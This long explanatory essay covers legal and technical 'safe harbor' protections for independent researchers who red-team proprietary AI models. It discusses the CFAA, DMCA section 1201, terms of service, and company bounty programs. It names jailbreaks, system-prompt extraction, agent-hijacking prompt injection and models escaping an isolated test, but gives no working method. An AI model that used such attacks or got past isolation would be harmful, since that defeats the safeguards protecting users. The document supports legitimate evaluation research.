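# Company commitments to protect independent evaluation of proprietary AI models

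## How outsiders test proprietary AI models, and what the law and the terms of service allow

Independent evaluation of an AI system is testing by people the developer neither employs nor directs. Academics, journalists, artists and security specialists do it, usually after a model's release, to find out whether the model leaks private data, gives dangerous instructions, treats some groups of people worse than others or reproduces copyrighted work. Much of it is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many results from such work, including safeguards that failed in languages with little training data and ways of undoing a model's safety training through the developer's customization service.

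The companies that own the most widely used AI models can stop outsiders from testing them, because the tests run on the companies' computers and under their terms of service. In some circumstances, the companies could also sue the testers. Since 2024, researchers have pressed them for a "safe harbor", a promise not to block or sue people who test in good faith, meaning people who look for flaws in order to get them fixed and who take care to avoid harm. The value of such a promise depends on how outsiders get access to a model and on what the law would otherwise let a company do to them.

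### Testing through an account

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Some developers publish this file, as Meta did with its Llama models. A researcher can then run the model on a private machine without showing the developer any prompts or needing an account that the developer could close. The researcher can also inspect the model's internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same version months later. The researcher is still bound by a license, and Llama 2's ended the right of use for anyone who brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation.

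The developer of a proprietary model keeps its weights private, so users reach the model by sending prompts to the company's servers. They can do this through a chat website or an API, which lets other programs send prompts automatically, and both normally require an account. Longpre and colleagues contrast chatbots with search engines, which anyone can use without logging in, and with social media, where many posts are public. Only the user who asked and the company can see a chatbot's answers. AI developers therefore have more control over who studies their products than those earlier platforms had.

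Testing through an account also limits what researchers can prove. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model itself declined, or the interface cut the answer short. The company may also change or retire the model during the study. Researchers accept these limits because millions of people use the deployed product, and a flaw in a downloadable model is weak evidence that a different, proprietary model has the same flaw.

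### From usage policy to suspension or lawsuit

A company's usage policy sets rules for how people may use its model, and it generally forbids many legal uses. The terms of service, the contract users accept when they sign up, make this policy binding. A user who breaks the policy therefore breaches the contract, and the company can close the account or sue.

Usage policies commonly prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists such attempts, along with harassment and weapons development, among the uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warned that users could lose access for circumventing its rules and safeguards.

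Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot will give self-harm instructions to a teenager who presents the request as a short story. The only way to find out is to ask, and because one refusal proves little, the psychologist asks in fifty different phrasings. The test finds a flaw only if the model produces text that the company's policy forbids. The company's records don't show the psychologist's purpose, so the requests look like those of a persistent user who wants the instructions. A company that enforced its policy to the letter would close the account, and it would do so sooner if the study were more thorough.

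A company can easily close a researcher's account without going to court or proving harm. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the leading developers' terms allowed termination without justification or appeal. Losing an account can disrupt several projects, since researchers often use the same one for more than one study. Companies have suspended researchers' accounts, and Midjourney, an image-generation company, has done so more often than others. A company could also take the much more drastic step of suing for breach of contract, and two federal statutes might give it stronger claims.

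### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, is the main US law against hacking. Its broadest provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It covers every computer that connects to the internet, including the servers that run a chatbot. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain or to further another crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

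Federal courts long disagreed about what "exceeds authorized access" meant in the CFAA. On the broad reading, using a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden was a crime, so violating a usage policy could be one too. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His login was valid, but department rules allowed searches only for police work. The majority held that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off-limits to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases. A bad motive for looking at permitted material is not enough. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. It reasoned that the broad reading would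 make it a federal crime to send a personal email from a work computer.

A researcher who logs in with a valid account and submits a prompt the terms forbid is in much the same position as Van Buren, because both had permission to access the system and broke a rule about how to use it. A CFAA claim over ordinary prompting is therefore weak, though not hopeless. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access under the law, or whether contracts and policies can too. A company could try to write its terms as limits on access instead of use, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled that out.

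The CFAA also lets the injured party sue for compensation and for a court order to stop the conduct. The plaintiff must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, including the cost of responding to an intrusion. That threshold looks low for a large company, but a prompt that elicits an offensive answer does not corrupt any files, and the Court observed in *Van Buren* that the statute's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harm of that kind.

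### Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act

Congress wrote section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) mainly with copy protection in mind, such as the kind used on film discs. Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. Software can be copyrighted, and chatbots have passwords, usage limits and filters, so researchers worried that bypassing one of these safeguards might violate the section.

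A plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving actual loss. If a court treated every adversarial prompt as a separate act, damages for an automated test of 10,000 prompts would be at least $2 million. The statute's exception for security testing covers only testers who have permission from the system's owner or operator, so it does not protect uninvited researchers.

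It is doubtful, however, that prompting circumvents anything. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, went through the usual research techniques in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024), while advising against an exemption that AI researchers had requested:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban still enters a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention.
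- **Rate limits.** A cap on the number of prompts per minute asks users to hold back. It does not require them to supply anything in order to get in, and a program that slows down to stay under the cap is complying with it.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** These are inputs worded so that a model gives an answer it would otherwise refuse. The system processes them like any other prompt, and since a nearly infinite variety of prompts passes the filters anyway, the filters do not control access in the statute's sense.

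The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on such exemptions, agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. The agency would consider it circumvention to trick a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places ahead of the user's text. The Register's opinion also rested on a thin factual record, and a court could disagree with it. Still, it is the most detailed official reading of the question, and it attributes researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms rather than to section 1201.

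### What a company can forgive and what it cannot

Under both statutes, the company can bring a civil suit and a public prosecutor can bring criminal charges. Criminal charges under section 1201 require a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from them, so a university study with no money at stake is very unlikely to be prosecuted under that section. The CFAA has no such exemption for educational institutions.

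A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Its consent still makes prosecution less likely, because both statutes depend on the absence of permission, and if the owner has authorized the testing in advance, there is little left to prosecute as unauthorized access. Consent does not help where the output is itself illegal. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly getting a model to generate certain content, especially certain images and videos, is a crime in some jurisdictions whatever the purpose, and that only governments can change this.

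### How software security dealt with the same problem

Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have faced this conflict for much longer. Companies threatened and sued academics who had exposed weaknesses in their products. Over time the industry settled on a bargain, which companies set out in vulnerability disclosure policies. The company names the systems that outsiders may test. Researchers stay within those systems, avoid disrupting the service, stop if they come across other people's data, and report any flaw promptly. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. After that they may publish, which gives the company a reason to act quickly. Many companies also pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid report.

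In return, the company offers a legal safe harbor. HackerOne, a firm that runs disclosure and bounty programs for other organizations, describes this as a statement that good-faith research is authorized and that the organization will not take legal action over it. HackerOne's advice on the wording addresses points where such statements have tended to fail. It says protection should apply by default, without requiring researchers to accept terms when they submit a report. It also says the company should not be the sole judge of good faith or be able to withdraw protection retroactively.

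The US government followed in May 2022, when the Department of Justice announced for the first time that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy, in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors, takes its definition of such research from the Copyright Office. Research is in good faith if the person accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, does so in a way meant to avoid harm to anyone, and uses the findings mainly to make that class of machines or services, or the people who use them, safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

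AI testing fits this definition poorly. A security flaw ordinarily gives someone access to data or functions that should be closed to them. A chatbot that gives worse career advice to women, or tells a distressed user how to self-harm, produces harmful output without giving anyone such access. The definition also mentions the safety of users, but only in describing how the researcher must use the findings, and the research must still concern a security flaw or vulnerability. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and, when it received none, wrote a separate safe harbor for AI research, which companies can adopt with or without its older one for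 security research.

Another part of the same policy narrows the gap in practice. The department will not charge anyone merely for breaking the terms of service of a website or service that is open to public registration, and most AI testing violates nothing but such terms. But once a company expressly withdraws permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the researcher has received and understood, the department regards further access as unauthorized. A researcher who opens a new account after such a letter may be safe under section 1201, on the Register's reading, but still face liability under the CFAA.

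The policy is also internal guidance that creates no right a defendant could enforce in court, and it does not affect civil suits, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* noted. Security researchers have an exemption from section 1201, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) renewed for three years. But the exemption covers testing on a lawfully acquired device or with the system owner's authorization, and someone who tests a hosted chatbot uninvited has neither.

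### Three kinds of outside evaluator

How much this matters to an evaluator depends on their relationship with the company. Unaffiliated researchers use ordinary accounts and choose their own questions without asking permission. The safe harbor debate is mainly about these researchers, who are the most independent of the company but also the most exposed to action by it.

Some outsiders test models by invitation or under contract. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers selected through applications. CyberScoop reports that the company commissions the work, decides who gets which task, and may call on some members for as little as five to ten hours a year. Other arrangements include research access programs, which may offer free usage credits or deeper access to the model, and the testing that government researchers have done on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These testers have permission,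 so hacking statutes hardly concern them as long as they stay within its scope. But the company chooses who gets access. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the odds of admission, and applicants to such programs often never learned that they had been rejected.

A newer idea is to embed outside evaluators in an AI company, with access close to an employee's. They could examine internal records and unreleased models that customers cannot reach through their accounts. An account suspension would matter little to them, because their agreement with the company would determine their access and what they could say afterwards.

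## The researchers' proposal: a legal and a technical safe harbor

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 other researchers, most of the group at American universities, asked AI companies to make two promises to outsiders who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten these testers. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or restrict their accounts. The researchers drafted wording for both promises and published their paper with an open letter urging companies to adopt them. The letter had more than 350 signatories, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025).

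### Why the authors wanted both promises

Many leading AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage third parties to find and report flaws in their products. OpenAI also wrote in its publication policy that the wider world should be able to evaluate its research and products. Yet the companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that finds such flaws, and the researchers wanted the terms to match the pledges.

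Longpre and colleagues' best argument is that usage policies discourage the people who would report a flaw more than the people who would exploit it. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with fraud ignores the policy and, after a ban, tries to open another account. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the account has much more to lose and will probably stay well away from anything the policy forbids. The researchers call this an asymmetry between malicious and non-malicious users, and it is why they thought a promise not to sue would be insufficient without a promise to protect researchers' accounts.

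Fear of losing an account can also change what researchers study. The authors describe an incentive to work on fairly harmless text prompts rather than disturbing images or models that operate other software, where the risks may be greater. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred from the start.

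Companies test their own models and invite some outsiders to help. The researchers welcome this but doubt that it is enough. A company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to represent users around the world, and a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest. Results from testing before release also go out of date. In an October 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) pointed out that companies keep retraining their models and updating the safeguards while people are using them.

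In the same talk, Longpre compared AI with software security, where researchers have established reporting channels and Google alone pays more than $12 million a year in rewards. An AI researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may not know whom to email at any of them. Some academics post such findings on social media immediately because they fear a rival group will publish first. A safe harbor would come with a reporting channel and a timetable, so companies would be more likely to hear about a flaw before the public did.

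Longpre called the commitments "an easy lift". That seems fair for the legal promise, which gives researchers no deeper access than they already have and doesn't protect anyone who breaks the law. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to find out which of its many suspicious accounts belong to researchers.

### The legal promise, clause by clause

The legal commitment begins with a general promise that the company will not bring or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with its vulnerability disclosure policy. Including threats was sensible because a lawyer's letter costs a company little and may well make a graduate student drop a project, even if the legal claim is weak. Researchers who study social media platforms have reported receiving such letters. Four further clauses deal with particular risks.

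The company gives up any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for bypassing the technical measures that protect its service. For a team that sends 5,000 adversarial prompts, this removes a remote risk of very large statutory damages. The clause matters less now because the Copyright Office has since taken the view that common research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A company that accepts this view gives up almost nothing by making the promise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reasoning as good news for researchers, even though they did not get their exemption.

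The company also declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, which removes the civil claim for unauthorized access. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can limit access to a computer. The declaration settles that question for the company, which could hardly argue that its usage policy made the same testing unauthorized.

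The draft authorizes "your security research", which suits a safe harbor for ordinary software, but the proposal as a whole covers every kind of output that a usage policy forbids. A company adopting the text would do better to authorize all research under the policy.

The waiver of the terms of service probably protects researchers the most. The company waives any restriction in its terms and usage policy that would prohibit the research, but only for the purposes of that research. It then can't sue the researchers for breach of contract, a claim that applies to forbidden prompts far more clearly than either statute does.

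The copyright proceeding made the waiver look more important. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and the Joint Academic Researchers both supported the exemption. They told the Copyright Office that terms of service were not a technical measure, but that several other obstacles, including the loss of an account, were (HPC and the Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office instead blamed the providers' terms of service and safety guidelines. An exemption from copyright law leaves those rules in force, but the company that wrote them can lift them at any time.

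The waiver may also help researchers get studies approved by their own institutions. Klyman and colleagues note that some research organizations put projects through legal or institutional review, where the terms of service could be an obstacle. A university lawyer will find it easier to approve a study whose method doesn't breach a contract.

The last clause concerns lawsuits by other people. A model might reveal a private person's medical history or reproduce a long passage from a novel, and that person or the publisher might sue the researcher. The company cannot waive someone else's claim, so it promises to take steps to make known that the researcher acted in good faith. Such a statement could help in court, but the company doesn't promise to defend the researcher or pay any damages. The abstract of the March 2024 paper used the word "indemnifying", which in law usually means covering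 someone's losses. The drafted clauses never promised this, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) changed the word to "protecting" in the conference version, *Position*, published in July.

The researchers' most important condition for a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was done in good faith, because the protection depends on that decision. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion for themselves.

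A company can make these promises without new legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that companies publish explicit testing permissions on their websites, provide a reporting channel for many kinds of harm, and commit not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities. After reading an early draft of the researchers' proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor from security research to research on flaws in its models and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety.

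Companies can also now use standard wording. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbor for AI research that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended outputs (HackerOne, 2026). According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programs get the older safe harbor for security research by default, but clients have to switch on the one for AI. Both concern legal action, so they address only the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed.

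### The technical promise

A company that has given up its right to sue can still end a study in seconds by closing the researcher's account. Under the researchers' proposed technical commitment, which is worded less strictly than the legal one, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research. An absolute promise would be hard to keep, because automated systems can flag an account before anyone at the company has checked who owns it. The researchers also want protection from rate limits, which can hinder research nearly as much as a ban. For example, a cap of 50 prompts a day would stretch a study of 5,000 prompts to 100 days.

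Under the commitment, the company may not limit research on the ground that it is "against the interests of our company". Critical findings depend on this clause more than on any other part of the technical promise, because the rest is about procedure. Without it, a company could answer every application within two weeks, give its reasons and hear appeals promptly, and still refuse research because it might damage the company's reputation. It could reject every study likely to show that its chatbot endangers teenagers and approve those likely to flatter the product.

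The clause limits reviewers to objections about how a researcher works, such as a risk to private data or disruption of the service. An accurate report of a dangerous flaw damages the company, and if reviewers could count that damage against a study, researchers would be penalized for finding flaws. Longpre and colleagues describe the commitments as protecting good-faith research "even when it exposes a company to criticism".

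A company will rarely admit that it closed an account to avoid bad publicity. It can instead cite the researcher's violation of its usage policy. The clause therefore needs the procedural promises, which require the company to give its reasons and let someone else examine them.

The first procedural promise is a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals. Applicants with no connections at the company would get an answer, and the reviewer would have less reason to prefer research favorable to the company. The company would also offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it had restricted for alleged misuse, and would reinstate the account if the restriction turned out to have penalized good-faith research.

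Reinstatement matters because a banned researcher can't always open a new account. The authors report blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, and say that repeated suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Their draft would restore the account but does not provide for refunds or make up for lost time.

### What researchers promise in return

Both promises protect only researchers who follow the company's rules for testers. Most of these rules come from disclosure policies in software security, which require researchers to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, withhold the details for the usual 90 days, avoid harming users or the service, and leave other people's data alone. The proposal widens the scope by letting researchers study any behavior of the model, including behavior that the usage policy forbids, within the systems that the company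 has opened to testing. Researchers must also withhold details whose release would break the law, and delete every copy of any personal data that a flaw exposes.

The delay before publication suits some AI flaws better than others. A company may be able to block a particular jailbreak prompt within 90 days, but if a model gives women worse career advice than it gives men, the cause may lie in its training and take much longer to correct. In either case, the researcher could publish at the end of the period. That helps researchers, many of whom said they didn't know whether to notify a company before publishing or how much of their method to reveal. Some had shared sensitive findings only with close contacts.

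Longpre describes the rules as verifiable, and they mostly are. Server logs show which systems a researcher tested, and the date of a report is easy to establish. Checking that someone has deleted every copy of leaked data is much harder.

The authors also use these duties to answer the fear that a safe harbor would shelter criminals. They follow a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on social media, in which protection depends on what people do, not who they are. Researchers must be able to justify their conduct afterwards, if necessary in court. A fraudster who claimed to have been doing research would have trouble explaining why they never sent the company a report. This works well for lawsuits, where a court can examine the whole episode afterwards. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, because the company has to decide while the suspicious prompts are still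 arriving.

### Deciding which accounts to protect

The proposal offers two ways to make that decision. In pre-review, a trusted outside institution approves researchers before they start. In post-review, researchers can challenge a suspension.

For pre-review, the company would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits authorize researchers. Each institution would give the researchers it chose access to its own API keys, the codes that identify whose program is sending prompts. The company could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be accountable for it. Meta had already tried something similar with social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The authors proposed running a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, a US government program through which companies and nonprofits share computing power and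 data with researchers.

This would save the company a lot of vetting and reduce its opportunities to favor friendly researchers, though it could still favor friendly institutions. The authors concede that the scheme would be badly limited if companies accepted only a few partners or left out their critics, so they wanted NAIRR to help choose the partners. The partners they suggested included universities abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, which develops open AI models. Institutions that have to answer for misuse may also hesitate to approve the alarming experiments that the safe harbor is meant to protect.

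The researchers propose post-review as an alternative for companies that don't want to share control over access. The company would publish its criteria, answer applications within a set time, explain its decisions and let people appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer. If it kept rejecting legitimate studies, other researchers could see this and put pressure on it. The drawback is that researchers get help only after their study has stopped.

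An appendix sketches a procedure that combines the two. Researchers file their plans in advance, a step called pre-registration, and the company consults the plan if it later flags the account. The procedure doesn't require the company to approve the plan before testing begins.

### How the procedure would handle a study of self-harm advice

Suppose a university team wants to know how often a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm to a user who claims to be fifteen. The team writes 100 scenarios and words each in 50 ways, for 5,000 prompts. Nearly all are requests for text that the usage policy forbids.

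Before sending any prompts, the team reads the company's disclosure policy and confirms that the chatbot is in scope. It then files its plan. The form requires the investigators' names, their API key, their university and proof that they work there, along with the research focus, the sensitive topics that will violate the usage policy, and the dates. The team enters self-harm as the topic and dates that span six weeks.

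On the third day the company's automated system flags the account, which has by then sent 1,400 requests about self-harm. An employee looks for a matching plan. If there were none, the company could suspend the account, and nothing in the appendix would stop it. Since there is one, the employee applies three tests:

1. **Does the account belong to a recognized academic or research institution?** The university is on a list that the company agreed in advance, ideally with guidance from NAIRR.
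2. **Do the violations fit the topics and dates in the plan?** They do. If the same account had also been asking for help with malware, or had carried on for months after the six weeks were up, the answer would be no.
3. **Is there evidence that the researchers have broken the disclosure policy?** Publishing a flaw without advance notice would count. The team has published nothing, so at this stage the test is easy to pass. It would matter more for a team with a record of earlier studies.

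The account qualifies for an exemption, so the team can ordinarily continue its work. Under the appendix, however, a company that still has concerns after all three tests may suspend the account. It must then contact the university or the supervisor named in the form and justify its decision. If the company found the volume of prompts suspicious, for example, it could stop the team's work even though the team had met every condition.

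When the team appeals, the reviewer compares the prompts with the plan and may ask the head of department whether the university supports the study. The proposal suggests a limit of about 30 days and published, standardized criteria. It says the reviewer would "ideally" be independent, so the company could still hear the appeal itself. In that case, the team's main defense would be the rule against the company protecting its own interests. Under that rule, the company may argue that the prompts don't match the plan, but not that the results would frighten parents.

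The team wins its 30-day appeal and gets its account back on day 33. The appeal was quick by legal standards, but it took a month of a six-week study, and the company, which updates the chatbot often, may have done so in the meantime. If so, the first 1,400 answers and the remaining 3,600 would come from different versions of the model, and the team would have to analyze them separately or start again.

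If one reply contains what appears to be a real person's account of a suicide attempt, with a name and a hometown, the team has to stop, report it at once and delete its copies. If the person later sued the university, the company would only have to make it known that the team had acted in good faith.

After the company fixes the leak, the team finishes the study and finds that the chatbot gave instructions in 200 of the 5,000 replies, or 4%. The team reports this through the platform where it filed its plan, so that the company can connect the flaw to the study. The company has 90 days to improve the safeguards before the team publishes its findings and newspapers cover them. The company cannot sue over the forbidden prompts, because it has waived the relevant terms and authorized the access. If it keeps its word, it also cannot close the account because of the coverage.

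A freelance artist or journalist who ran the same tests would have less protection. The general wording of the commitments covers anyone who acts in good faith, but the first requirement of the procedure in the appendix is affiliation with a recognized institution. That would exclude some of the people the authors set out to help. The paper lists no institution for Reid Southen, one of its 23 authors and an artist who had tested Midjourney's image generator. By 2025, Klyman and colleagues were describing the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers".

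### Limits that the authors admit

The legal promise covers only civil claims, so it does not help where generating an output is itself a crime. The researchers recommend that governments issue clear guidance for testers and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. A full guarantee might need a statute, but prosecutors can offer some reassurance without one, as the Justice Department did in its 2022 policy on security research. Criminal liability is less of a concern for the self-harm study than for a test for illegal sexual images, because requesting text about self-harm is much less likely to be a crime in itself.

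The authors wrote the commitments for the United States. The general promise not to sue has no geographical limit, but the detailed clauses name only American statutes, so a researcher in Germany or India could face laws that the draft does not mention. The authors also expect that companies may adapt their policies to each region, as search engines and social media platforms do. Two members of an international team could then have different protection for the same experiment. The authors leave this problem to future work.

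Intellectual property is a more serious obstacle, because it gives companies a reason to refuse. The authors expect companies to worry about their trade secrets and about sensitive data that a model might reveal. Disclosure policies often forbid researchers to publish such material, but each additional researcher might ignore the rule. The authors acknowledge but do not resolve the tension between giving more people access and making sure they all comply. They also write that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments, and that weighing more testing against more misuse requires evidence that nobody had yet gathered.

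## The companies' position: why they accept outside testing and why they keep control of it

The large AI developers say they want outsiders to test their models, and some pay for it. Most prefer to choose the testers and set the task, and few have promised not to penalize uninvited testers, a protection known as a safe harbor. In their policies and announcements, the companies give reasons for accepting outside testing and for controlling it, but several of their reasons for control are weak grounds for refusing a safe harbor.

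### What companies gain from outside testing

Outsiders find flaws that companies miss. In the July 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI said that it tests new systems thoroughly but "can't predict every way people will use or misuse our technology". A company can't fix flaws it doesn't know about, and Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers don't report what they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They blame the lack of legal protection for researchers and the lack of a system for passing reports on.

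Outside testing also costs the companies little. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for a typical security flaw and at most $20,000 for any flaw. It offered nothing for jailbreaks, but asked people to submit them through a form so that its researchers could improve the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also invites reports of jailbreaks, with enough detail for staff to replicate them, and mentions no payment. A company can therefore receive the results of a university team's six-week study without paying for the work.

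Companies do pay outside testers when they want something specific. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of prompts. To earn the money, a tester must use the jailbreak to extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats.

Customers and regulators are more likely to believe an outside tester than the company itself. OpenAI says that third-party assessors protect it against "self-confirmation". *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes their work as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic lists its outside testers, bounties and reporting channels in an account of how it meets voluntary commitments, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

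HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in safe harbors, tells clients that researchers, customers and perhaps regulators will come to expect one. It also suggests that a safe harbor could help a company legally, because many privacy laws distinguish between authorized and unauthorized activity. If a researcher gets a chatbot to reveal a customer's address, a company that had authorized the test might have a better argument that no reportable data breach took place.

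Refusing all protection would also be hard to reconcile with the companies' public statements. Longpre and colleagues collected several of these statements in 2024. Anthropic planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, Google promised to expand its bounties to encourage research on AI safety, and Meta credited internal and external red teams with helping to improve its AI. But some of the statements describe testers the company selects. Inflection, the developer of the Pi chatbot, wrote about outside experts it commissions. A company could keep that kind of promise without allowing anyone to test its models uninvited.

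People who intend harm will test the models anyway. Anthropic seems to accept this, since one stated aim of its bounty is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel. Once a jailbreak is online, attackers can use it whether or not the company knows about it, so the company is better off if somebody reports it. This is a better argument for a safe harbor than the others, because a few invited testers can supply expertise and credibility, but the first person to notice a new jailbreak may well be someone the company has never vetted.

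### Why companies keep control

Misuse is the companies' most serious worry. OpenAI says controlling access to its models through an API lets it enforce its policies. An exemption for researchers would weaken that control if people could get the exemption by posing as researchers.

The harm someone can do by falsely claiming to be a researcher depends on the subject of the test. If they get a chatbot to insult them, little harm follows. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, so Anthropic shares the biological questions in its bounty only with participants it has accepted. Its safeguards also restrict some cybersecurity work that both defenders and attackers do, such as searching for vulnerabilities, and professionals can apply for access to certain models to do it. Vetting seems reasonable for both subjects but is much harder to justify for a study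 of biased career advice.

Vetting also doesn't guarantee that a test will be safe. In 2026, the security company Irregular, one of OpenAI's chosen testing partners, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but OpenAI reported that a setup error let the models reach it. OpenAI concluded that the security around models has to improve as their capabilities do. That is a good reason to set strict technical rules for testers who give a capable model hacking tools, but not to restrict a psychologist who types questions into a chatbot.

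User privacy is another concern. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to avoid other people's communications, not to keep any data they collect, and to report accidental access. These rules clearly make sense for someone probing a company's servers. A researcher who prompts a model from their own account normally can't see other users' conversations, although the model may repeat personal details from its training data. In either case, the company can protect users by setting rules for what researchers do with the data. The 2024 safe harbor proposal included such rules, and a company can apply them without choosing the researchers.

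Companies also have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI limits access to "high-value algorithmic secrets" even among its own staff. A model can reveal some secrets in its answers, and the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers outputs that disclose proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. Anthropic requires participants in its model safety bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is a good reason to be careful about giving outsiders deeper access than customers have, but a weaker reason to ban tests through an ordinary account, because a competitor can open one too.

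The work of sorting reports is a more mundane concern, but it probably matters a great deal in practice. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. Many reports are also unreliable. Anthropic asks for a working demonstration of each security flaw, and under its May 2026 rules it may close false or merely theoretical reports generated by automated scanners or AI. For attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts only those that work at least half the time.

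Longpre and Appel propose to reduce this burden with a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a coordination center that would pass each report to all the companies affected. Anthropic now asks researchers who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. The work of sorting reports justifies small rewards and slow replies, and it is somewhat relevant to whether a company can promise to protect researchers' accounts. But a company with more reports than it can handle can still promise not to sue the people who send them.

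The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. It points out that internal teams know their own systems best. However, the safe harbor proposal does not call for replacing those teams.

### What companies have offered since 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made commitments to the White House in July 2023. The commitment on outside testing suggested bounties, contests and prizes as ways to encourage reports of weaknesses, including unsafe behavior. A company could meet it by holding a competition for a few dozen people of its choice, without changing its terms of service or giving up the right to sue.

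According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic described its expanded bounty for jailbreaks as in line with the White House commitments. Experienced researchers could apply for an invitation, and Anthropic chose among the applicants.

OpenAI went further in late January 2024, after seeing a draft of the researchers' proposal. Its bounty rules in force that July offer a safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows them, and they override any conflicting agreement. That should include the usage policy, which otherwise forbids much of this research.

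The wording is confusing, however, because the same rules put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" and tell researchers to test only in-scope systems. The most sensible reading is that a jailbreak earns no reward but the person who finds it is still protected, since otherwise the promise would cover almost nothing. A cautious university lawyer might want that in writing. Longpre and colleagues also found the scope of the January change ambiguous.

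Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, wrote an exception for testers into its usage policy. In early 2024 the policy stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". Testers had to report forbidden outputs immediately and could use them only to document the results responsibly. Cohere did not promise to refrain from suing, but a tester who met these conditions would not have broken the policy, so the company would have less reason to close the account or sue.

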